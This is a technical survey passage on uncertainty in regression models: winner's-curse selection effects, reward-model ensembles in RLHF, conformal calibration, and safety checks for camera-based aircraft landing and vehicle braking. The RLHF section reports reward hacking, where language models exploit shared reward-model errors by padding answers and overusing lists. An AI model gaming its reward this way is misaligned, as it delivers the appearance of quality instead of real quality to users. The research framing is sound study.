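Real errors can be systematic rather than independent and random. A model may be accurate on its data but consistently too optimistic elsewhere, and a search for high predictions can find that region. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with a model that predicts an outcome from a treatment. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated on data from randomly assigned treatments, but its form is wrong. In one version, the treatment with the highest prediction is predicted to achieve 95% of the best achievable outcome, but its actual outcome is zero. Evaluation on a separate sample doesn't prevent this.

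Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a model can explain almost all the variance in a set of candidates and still pick the worst one. On one of three design tasks for which they knew every candidate's true value, they fitted two linear models the same way, and each overestimated about 25% of random candidates by more than a set tolerance. When the models chose from 1,000 candidates, one never overestimated its choice by that much and the other always did.

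A wider search did not always raise the failure rate. On another task, the failure rate of random forests fell to zero as the number of candidates grew. A likely reason is that a forest can't predict a value above the highest in its training data. This limit caused the tree models' failures in extrapolation, but here it prevents extremely high predictions.

In model-based reinforcement learning, the search can also weaken the link between uncertainty and error. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained ensembles to simulate two robots. For the running robot, the rank correlation between the ensemble's predicted standard deviation and its actual error was 0.82 on recordings of other control programs, but 0.61 on the movements of programs that had learned to exploit the simulator's errors. For the hopping robot, it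 was 0.79 in both cases.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The usual remedy is to search for a high value of

$$\mu(x) - \lambda\,u(x),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the prediction, $u(x)$ its stated uncertainty and $\lambda$ a constant that the designer chooses. If $u$ is the standard deviation and $\lambda$ is 2, this is roughly the lower end of a 95% interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for rewards in a learned simulator, often with the disagreement of an ensemble as $u$. In the experiments of *MOPO* (2020), penalties based on ensemble disagreement and on learned variances both performed much better than no penalty. For design problems, *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025) reviews similar methods, including models trained to give mediocre predictions for designs far from the data.

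A penalty can't remove the selection effect. If all 100 mixes have the same stated uncertainty, the penalty lowers every score equally, so the same mix wins. The lower end of the winner's 95% interval is still above its true strength 92% of the time. To keep that risk at 2.5%, the engineer would have to subtract 3.48 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

The penalty helps when uncertainties differ, because an unpenalised search favours the least certain candidates. *Decision System Engineering* gives the example of ten bidders for an item worth the same to all of them. A bidder with a perfect estimate wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

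Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2 MPa for 90 familiar mixes and 10 MPa for ten unfamiliar ones, and all the mixes have the same true strength. Without a penalty, an unfamiliar mix ranks first about 97% of the time. Subtracting two standard deviations from each prediction reduces this to about 17%. But if the model understates the uncertainty of the unfamiliar mixes by a factor of 2.3, as the deep ensemble did on average under hard shift in the tests by Lawal and colleagues, an unfamiliar mix ranks first about 84% of the time. The penalty therefore depends on accurate uncertainty estimates for the inputs where those estimates are least reliable.

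### Reward models learn from choices but output scores

Reward models bring a further difficulty, because most of them learn from a classification task. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and training fits the probability that people prefer the first answer:

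$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Developers then treat the score as a regression model's output and train a language model to maximize it.

The probability in the formula is a classifier's confidence about one comparison. It doesn't show how far a single score may be off, and *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models provide no uncertainty for the score. Nobody observes true scores, so developers who have only choices can't directly check how often a score interval contains the true score.

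The lack of a fixed zero point also affects ensembles. Two reward models can agree on every comparison while one gives scores 100 points higher, and the gap between their scores would then not measure uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore added a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each compared pair towards zero.

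### What ensembles of reward models achieve

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies them to three invented answers, the third of which is poor but has a style that all five models overrate.

| Rule | Scores 7, 7, 7, 7, 2 | Scores 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | Scores 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 (poor answer) |
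|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Minimum | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The two cautious rules reject the first answer in favour of the second because one model gives the first a low score. No rule rejects the third, because an ensemble's spread doesn't reflect errors that its members share.

Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human judges to measure the "true" score. A language model wrote up to 12,500 answers per prompt, and they kept the one with the highest combined score (best-of-n). Ensembles improved the final true score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels included, the true score eventually fell when answers were chosen by the ensemble's mean score, but not under either of the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning,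 the cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. For summaries of online posts, they measured how often a larger reward model scored the best-of-n summary higher than one from the original language model. The rate was 85.3% with one reward model, 87.3% with five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. The choice of combination rule made little difference.

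Members of even the separately pretrained ensembles shared errors that reinforcement learning exploited. In a test of helpful answers, the share written as lists rose from about 8% in the human preference data to roughly 50% after reinforcement learning, and summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this with a proof that adding members removes their independent errors but still leaves the language model trained towards the bias they share.

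Newer work has explained the rules better without showing that the variance penalty is reliably superior. Hahami and colleagues derive all three from one formula for the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ of $K$ reward models:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \frac{e^{-r_1/\beta} + \dots + e^{-r_K/\beta}}{K}.$$

The formula approaches the mean of the ensemble's scores when $\beta$ is very large and the minimum when $\beta$ is very small. For Gaussian scores, it approaches the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$ as the ensemble grows. With $\beta = 1$, the first answer in the table gets 3.6. A variance estimated from five members has a typical relative error of about 71%, so the variance penalty is very noisy.

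Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimated that four reward models carried about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test, five reward models were used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. For 44 problems, at least one of the answers was correct. Selecting by mean score picked a correct answer for 12 of these problems, and selecting with an uncertainty penalty did so for 13, which is no meaningful difference. Using five models instead of one did reduce how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. The test had little power to distinguish the two selection rules because the small language model that wrote the answers was correct on only 3% of attempts.

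Penalizing unfamiliar answers has produced larger gains. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The network's error is larger on unusual answers, and they subtract it from the reward model's score. The table shows the share of correct answers when the system chose from 512 answers.

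| Test problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The reward model alone had reached 79.3% on GSM8K when it had fewer answers to choose from, so the penalty mainly prevented a decline. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The penalty's success on those sets is stronger evidence that the reward model was misleading than that the penalty measured the reward model's errors well.

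Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, apply conformalised quantile regression to reward scores and give answers with wide intervals less influence on training. In their example, a request for a brief tip gets four answers with an average score of 9. A padded answer scores 20 and a good one scores 8, so standard training would reinforce the padded answer and discourage the good one. They report less exploitation of the reward model on three datasets. However, their coverage guarantee requires new answers to be exchangeable with the calibration answers, and training the language model to score highly breaks that condition.

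### Measuring the winners

Calibration on random candidates doesn't carry over to candidates chosen because the model rates them highly. Ma and Zhao used 120 measured candidates to set conformal lower bounds that should fail 20% of the time. That rate held for new random candidates, but the bounds failed for up to 99% of those chosen for their high ratings.

Their alternative is to calibrate on winners, the candidates the model selects. The engineer repeatedly draws a fresh pool of candidates and measures only the one the model chooses. With the same number of measurements, 120, the resulting bounds failed at most 15% of the time in all 16 configurations. As in ordinary conformal prediction, this works because the calibration data are exchangeable with the next case. Here, both are winners of independent pools of the same size.

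The result holds only for that model, pool size and source of candidates. After the researchers changed the objective, another 120 measurements restored valid bounds in all 24 cases. Taking new measurements after a change is practical for a design campaign with a fixed model, but much harder in reinforcement learning, where the program that produces the candidates changes with every update.

### Inputs that someone alters on purpose

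A person can also deliberately alter an input to change a model's output, including its uncertainty estimate. Most research on this concerns classifiers, but *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) also covers Bayesian regression. On house-price data, small changes to the inputs reduced the average gap between the prediction and the attacker's target from 2.27 to 0.36. In a small Bayesian network that predicts wine quality, altered measurements raised the predicted probability of a score above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 90%. The predictive variance rose too, but the distribution was centred on the wrong value.

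Raising the uncertainty was hard for inputs well inside the training range, because the variance of a linear model with known noise grows only as the input moves away from the data. The main regression experiments tried to widen the distributions, so they don't show how easily someone could make an interval falsely narrow, which would be more dangerous for a braking system. In the classification experiments, lowering the uncertainty was possible but harder than raising it.

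In *Deep Evidential Regression*, Amini and colleagues altered images to make a depth network's predictions wrong and found that its estimated uncertainty rose along with its error. This is encouraging, but the alterations targeted only the predictions. Someone who also targets the uncertainty may be able to keep it low as the error grows.

Altered inputs break conformal guarantees too, because they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) restores coverage, including for regression, by computing limits on how much a network's output can change when its input changes by up to an amount the designer sets in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes.

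## What does safety-critical use demand of a regression model's uncertainty?

A safety-critical system uses a predicted number to choose an action, so what it needs from the uncertainty estimate depends on the consequences of each wrong action. In the braking example, only overestimating the distance is dangerous, so the control software needs a lower bound and has little need for an upper one.

### From costs to a one-sided bound

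Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as costly as braking without need. If $p$ is the probability that the obstacle is nearer than the car's stopping distance of 35 m, waiting has an expected cost of $1000\,p$ and braking has an expected cost of $1-p$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.1\%.$$

The car should brake whenever the 0.1% quantile of the predictive distribution is below 35 m. For a Gaussian, this quantile lies 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 m, a prediction of 40 m puts the quantile at 33.8 m, so the car brakes. It could wait if the prediction were above 41.2 m. With a standard deviation of 8 m, the prediction would have to be above 59.7 m. A quantile network can learn the 0.1% quantile directly, because the pinball loss at this level weights a metre of overestimated distance about 1,000 times as heavily as a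 metre of underestimated distance.

A fixed collision cost is a simplification. With the braking assumptions used so far, a car that starts to brake 34 m from an obstacle hits it at about 13 km/h, and one that starts at 25 m hits it at about 42 km/h. If the cost grows with impact speed, the decision depends on the whole lower tail of the distribution, not just one quantile.

The same cost rule works for a classifier that estimates the probability of "obstacle in the lane". Its engineers choose the classes before training, so they know which probability to calibrate. But the event "nearer than 35 m" changes with the car's speed, becoming "nearer than 104 m" at 130 km/h. A regression model therefore needs correct tail probabilities at every distance that could be the stopping distance. A standard 90% interval doesn't provide them. Its lower end is the 5% quantile, so even a perfectly calibrated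 interval lets through 50 times as many dangerous cases as the cost rule allows.

Other decisions need both ends of the interval. According to UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?* (2026), measurements from MRI scans guide critical treatment decisions for brain tumours, though doctors often judge the size by eye or in only two dimensions. A model might estimate a volume of 20 cm³ in one scan and 25 cm³ in the next, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm³. If the errors are independent, the estimated growth is 5 cm³ with a standard deviation of 2.8 cm³, which leaves about a 4% chance that the tumour has not grown. Overlooking growth delays treatment, while a false finding of growth can lead doctors to abandon a treatment that works. Errors shared by both scans cancel here, so if the model overestimates both volumes by 3 cm³, the difference is still correct.

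### Why 95% intervals say little about rare failures

A failure rate of 0.1% per decision is far too high for a system that makes many such decisions. If the target is one dangerous overestimate in 10 million cases, the ranking rule of conformal prediction requires 9,999,999 calibration cases for a finite bound, and the largest error among them sets that bound. The cases must be exchangeable with those in use, so thousands of frames from one drive add little to the calibration set. If a car meets ten relevant obstacles per hour, collecting the cases takes a million hours of driving. Showing by testing alone that the target is met takes about three times as many cases, because zero failures in $n$ independent cases only rule out failure rates above about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence).

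Engineers can avoid collecting so much data by assuming a shape for the error distribution. The table shows the share of errors that exceed a given multiple of the standard deviation, in either direction, for a Gaussian distribution and for a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance.

| Multiple of the standard deviation | Gaussian | Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| 1.64 (90% interval) | 10% | 8.7% |
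| 1.96 (95% interval) | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 6 in 10 million | 1.3 in 1,000 |

If an engineer assumes Gaussian errors but the errors actually follow a t distribution, the 95% intervals cover 94.7% of the true values. Distinguishing this from 95% coverage takes about 30,000 test cases. The 90% intervals cover slightly more than 90%. But errors beyond five standard deviations are more than 2,000 times as frequent as the Gaussian assumption implies.

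The assumed error distribution also determines whether the bound is useful. To keep dangerous overestimates to one in 10 million, the bound has to lie 5.2 standard deviations below the prediction for Gaussian errors and about 30 for the t distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 m, the margin is 10 m for Gaussian errors and 61 m for the t distribution, and a car that subtracted 61 m from every distance could hardly drive in traffic.

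Heavy tails occur in practice. Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, studied networks that locate keypoints, such as knees and ankles, in photographs of people. They froze each trained network, added outputs for the uncertainty of each position, and calibrated these on held-out images with either a Gaussian or a Student's t distribution. For one large network, the average gap between stated and actual coverage was 2.5 percentage points before calibration, 6.0 after calibration with the Gaussian, and 0.2 after calibration with the t distribution. The Gaussian made coverage worse even though it brought the stated variances closer to the squared errors.

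Klushyn and colleagues link the heavy tails to the loss used to train such networks, which gives almost no weight to very large errors, so training does little to correct them. The t distribution clearly describes these data better. But the researchers measured coverage only at levels from 1% to 99%, and a good fit there can't confirm the shape of the tail at a probability of one in 10 million.

### Counting faults instead of checking the number

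Aravantinos and Schlicht pointed out in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (2020) that only a whole system, such as a car, can be safe or unsafe. Under ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, engineers list the hazards of the whole vehicle, derive safety goals with a required level of rigour, and only then set requirements for a component such as a neural network.

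At that level, a fault is either present or absent. To define a fault in a predicted quantity, the engineer has to choose a tolerance, and may define several faults with different tolerances and different required rigour. An uncertainty estimate then serves as an alarm, judged by its diagnostic coverage, the share of faults it detects. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider measuring this share more promising than trying to establish whether the uncertainty itself is realistic.

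For example, a fault could be defined as an overestimate of more than 5 m. If 100,000 test cases contain 100 faults and the alarm detects 90 of them, its diagnostic coverage is 90% and one case in 10,000 contains an undetected fault. The stated standard deviations could all be wrong by the same factor, since a suitable threshold would compensate. This makes validation easier, but very low failure rates still take many examples to test. To get from one fault in 1,000 cases to one undetected fault in 10 million, the alarm may miss only one fault in 10,000, and testing that requires well over 10,000 examples of faults. Diagnostic coverage, like interval coverage, also may not hold in conditions that differ from the test conditions, such as fog when the tests were done in sunshine.

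Besides triggering alarms, uncertainty estimates are used in navigation systems to combine sensors. A Kalman filter weights each measurement by the inverse of its reported variance, so the reported standard deviations have to be correct in metres. Suppose a camera and a satellite receiver both have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 m, but the camera's software reports 1 m. The filter gives the camera 80% of the weight and calculates a combined standard deviation of 0.9 m, when the actual figure is 1.6 m.

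### Landing an aircraft by camera

A published design for landing aircraft uses the uncertainty both for weighting and as an alarm. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained networks to find the four corners of a runway in a camera image (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*). The software calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from these corner positions and the known coordinates of the real corners.

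For each corner, the network computes a coarse map of scores over the image. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted average of the map positions is the predicted corner. As in any mean-variance network, the uncertainty comes from a separate output, not from this softmax. Here that output is a standard deviation for each horizontal and vertical coordinate. On validation images from a public collection of runway approaches, three versions had average errors between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with an ordinary output layer.

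The version chosen for the further tests was slightly overconfident. Valentin and colleagues estimate that raising every standard deviation by about 20% would make it fully calibrated on the validation images. For Gaussian errors, this overconfidence would have little effect on 95% intervals, which would still cover 90% of the true values, but it would make errors beyond five stated standard deviations about 50 times as frequent as stated.

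More importantly, the network can be confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. Valentin and colleagues therefore adapted a consistency check that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). It works as follows:

1. Find the position and orientation of the aircraft that best fit the four predicted corners, with more weight on coordinates that have small standard deviations.
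2. Calculate where the corners should appear in the image from there.
3. Divide the difference between each predicted and calculated coordinate by the stated standard deviation, then square the results and add them up.
4. Reject the image if the sum $S$ exceeds a threshold.

The four corners provide eight coordinates, and the fit uses up six of them, three for position and three for orientation. If the errors are Gaussian with the stated standard deviations, $S$ then follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

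$$P(S > s) = e^{-s/2}.$$

A threshold of 13.8 rejects one good image in 1,000. If all standard deviations are too small by a factor of 1.2, $S$ grows by a factor of 1.44 and false alarms rise to about 8 in 1,000. Standard deviations that are too large shrink $S$, which reduces false alarms but hides faults. Valentin and colleagues generally prefer slight underconfidence and write that it keeps the check sensitive, but their formula implies that it makes the check less sensitive.

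In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too near. No aircraft position fits such a runway, so the differences were large and the check rejected the image. Valentin and colleagues then simulated the same error in all validation images. The resulting sums were clearly separate from those for the normal images, which closely followed the theoretical distribution. This is good evidence that the check can detect one large fault of a type it is well suited to detect. The researchers reported no results for smaller faults, which also matter when an aircraft is close to the ground.

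The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with one another. If the network places every corner exactly where it would appear from a point 50 m higher, the fit returns a position 50 m too high and all differences are zero. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated and fails completely if they are perfectly correlated. Even with independent errors, only a quarter of the scaled squared error (two of eight dimensions) shows up in the differences on average, and the rest goes into the estimated position and orientation. Using eight landmarks instead of four would raise this share to ten sixteenths, but it would not reveal a consistent error, just as adding ensemble members doesn't reveal an error that all of them share.

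### From pixels to metres

Pilots and autopilots need the uncertainty in metres, so the software has to convert it from pixels. In an earlier paper on the same problem, Valentin and colleagues compared three ways to do this. The fastest treats the relation between corner positions and aircraft position as linear near the estimate, and took about a hundredth of the computing time of the other two. It was usually calibrated, but was overconfident in some scenarios.

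The same paper notes that combining successive images with a Kalman filter assumes their errors are independent, which is usually false for a camera that takes many images per second. If the filter averages 30 images with the same error, its reported standard deviation is 5.5 times too small. The paper suggests using only images far enough apart in time, or a filter built for correlated errors.

Klushyn and colleagues, several of whom work at Airbus, also applied their keypoint method to runways. They left the trained network unchanged and only added uncertainty outputs, because changing its predictions may require evaluating or certifying it again. The Gaussian fitted much better on images from an internal collection of landings than on photographs of people, probably because runways vary less in shape and have fewer hidden parts. The better fit is useful here because the navigation filter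 requires Gaussian uncertainties. Removing the most uncertain keypoints improved coverage further.

The uncertainties were less well calibrated after conversion to metres. When the runway is far away and fills only a few pixels, small pixel errors produce large position errors and the linear approximation becomes inaccurate. The conversion also treats the camera's mounting and lens parameters as exact, so improving the pixel uncertainties cannot correct for errors in those parameters.

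The most serious failure came on a foggy approach to the airport of Charlotte, North Carolina, in conditions that differed from the training data. The system failed in several frames, and its stated uncertainties did not consistently reflect this. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that such cases require additional mechanisms, such as a model of epistemic uncertainty that can flag unfamiliar images. The tests under distribution shift described earlier give reason to doubt that this would be enough by itself.

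### What standards and regulators ask

The most specific document on the subject is *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), also known as DIN SPEC 92005, from the German standards institute DIN. A DIN SPEC is a faster and less formal publication than a full standard. This one contains requirements and recommendations on calibration, overconfidence and integration into the surrounding system, and covers calibration measures for both categories and continuous quantities. One of its two worked examples is a regression problem, landing a drone with several sensors, and the other is recognizing traffic signs. A related DIN specification, *Goals, Methods and Metrics for Automated/Semi-Automated Runtime Monitoring of AI Systems* (2025), covers detecting a loss of performance during use.

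An international counterpart is still at an early stage. ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification, TS 25223, on 6 August 2024 under the working title *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, and in mid-2026 it was still listed at that stage. According to the proposal, which the British standards body BSI published for comment under the same title, the project is needed because training data often cannot represent all the conditions of use, and because existing standards on AI robustness and functional safety don't treat uncertainty in detail.

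The 2024 standard ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety and AI in road vehicles. According to BSI, its scope includes safety-related properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to build a convincing safety argument. This fits Aravantinos and Schlicht's view that an uncertainty estimate is one part of an argument about the whole vehicle.

In European aviation, the rules are still proposals. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance that lists the particular sources of uncertainty in machine learning among the main challenges, but EASA says this guidance is not yet definitive. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply this general framework to the individual areas of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, the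 agency published a third version of its guidance, which adds systems that operate with little or no human involvement, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says an applicant's evidence has to show that the system works safely within a "declared operational domain". Regulators should ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, and how the operator will detect changes in the data and declining performance after deployment. The paper doesn't specify a coverage level or a calibration measure, so an applicant with a regression model has to propose and defend the measure, the acceptable value and the test conditions.

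The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a path towards assurance, not a finished set of requirements. It identifies the underlying difficulty as the lack of engineering principles for systems whose abilities are learned rather than designed.

### Uncertainty that does not fit into an interval

Ben Recht, who writes about machine learning and forecasting, doubts that users need better intervals. In *Unimaginative Uncertainty* (2026), he argues that people treat uncertainty quantification as almost synonymous with error bars, although most uncertainty cannot be quantified. The probability attached to an interval depends on a chain of modelling decisions that nobody can verify, and no second interval covers the uncertainty about those decisions. He writes that a good engineer simply doubles the error bars. He thinks people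 want a plan for what to do when the forecast is wrong and how to recover.

Doubling the width of the deep ensemble's 95% intervals would have raised their coverage from 60% to about 91% under hard shift in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, if the errors were Gaussian and centred on zero. But it would have been far too little for the yacht data, where the typical error grew by a factor of 70. Under normal conditions, a car that doubles its safety margin also brakes for many obstacles when it could have waited.

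Recht's examples are mainly economic forecasts, and part of his argument is weaker for machines. Nobody can repeat the first quarter of 2027 to check a growth forecast, but a car estimates distances millions of times, so engineers can compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies in the conditions they have sampled. A variance also has a definite use in a navigation filter. His objection still applies fully to conditions nobody has sampled and faults nobody has thought of, such as a bent camera mounting or a systematic error in the training labels. An interval computed from past errors contains no information about these.

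One engineering response is to restrict the conditions in which the system may operate. EASA's 2024 guidance uses Daedalean's camera-based landing aid as an example. AIN (2024) reports that the aid gives the pilot the aircraft's position relative to the runway, an uncertainty, and a flag showing whether the output is valid. It is intended only for hard-surface runways in daytime and good visibility. This excludes approaches like the foggy one at Charlotte, so nobody has to estimate how wrong the network would be there. The pilot can see whether there is fog and can still land without the aid. However, a weather restriction does not protect against a bent mounting, because the system then fails in permitted conditions.

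The other response is to add a check that relies on different information, which can reduce the testing needed to support a very low failure rate. If a camera and a radar each dangerously overestimate a distance once in 3,200 cases, and their failures are independent, both do so together about once in 10 million cases. Supporting each sensor's rate takes about 10,000 test cases without a failure, while testing the combined system directly would take 30 million.

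Aravantinos and Schlicht note that redundancy reduces failure rates only if the failures are independent. If one in 100 of the camera's failures has a cause that also makes the radar fail, such as very heavy rain, the joint failure rate rises to about one in 320,000. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal this, since 10,000 cases would contain about three camera failures and most likely no joint failure. Engineers therefore have to use the design to argue for independence, for example by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles and training their models on separately labelled data. They also have to exclude known shared causes from the permitted operating conditions.
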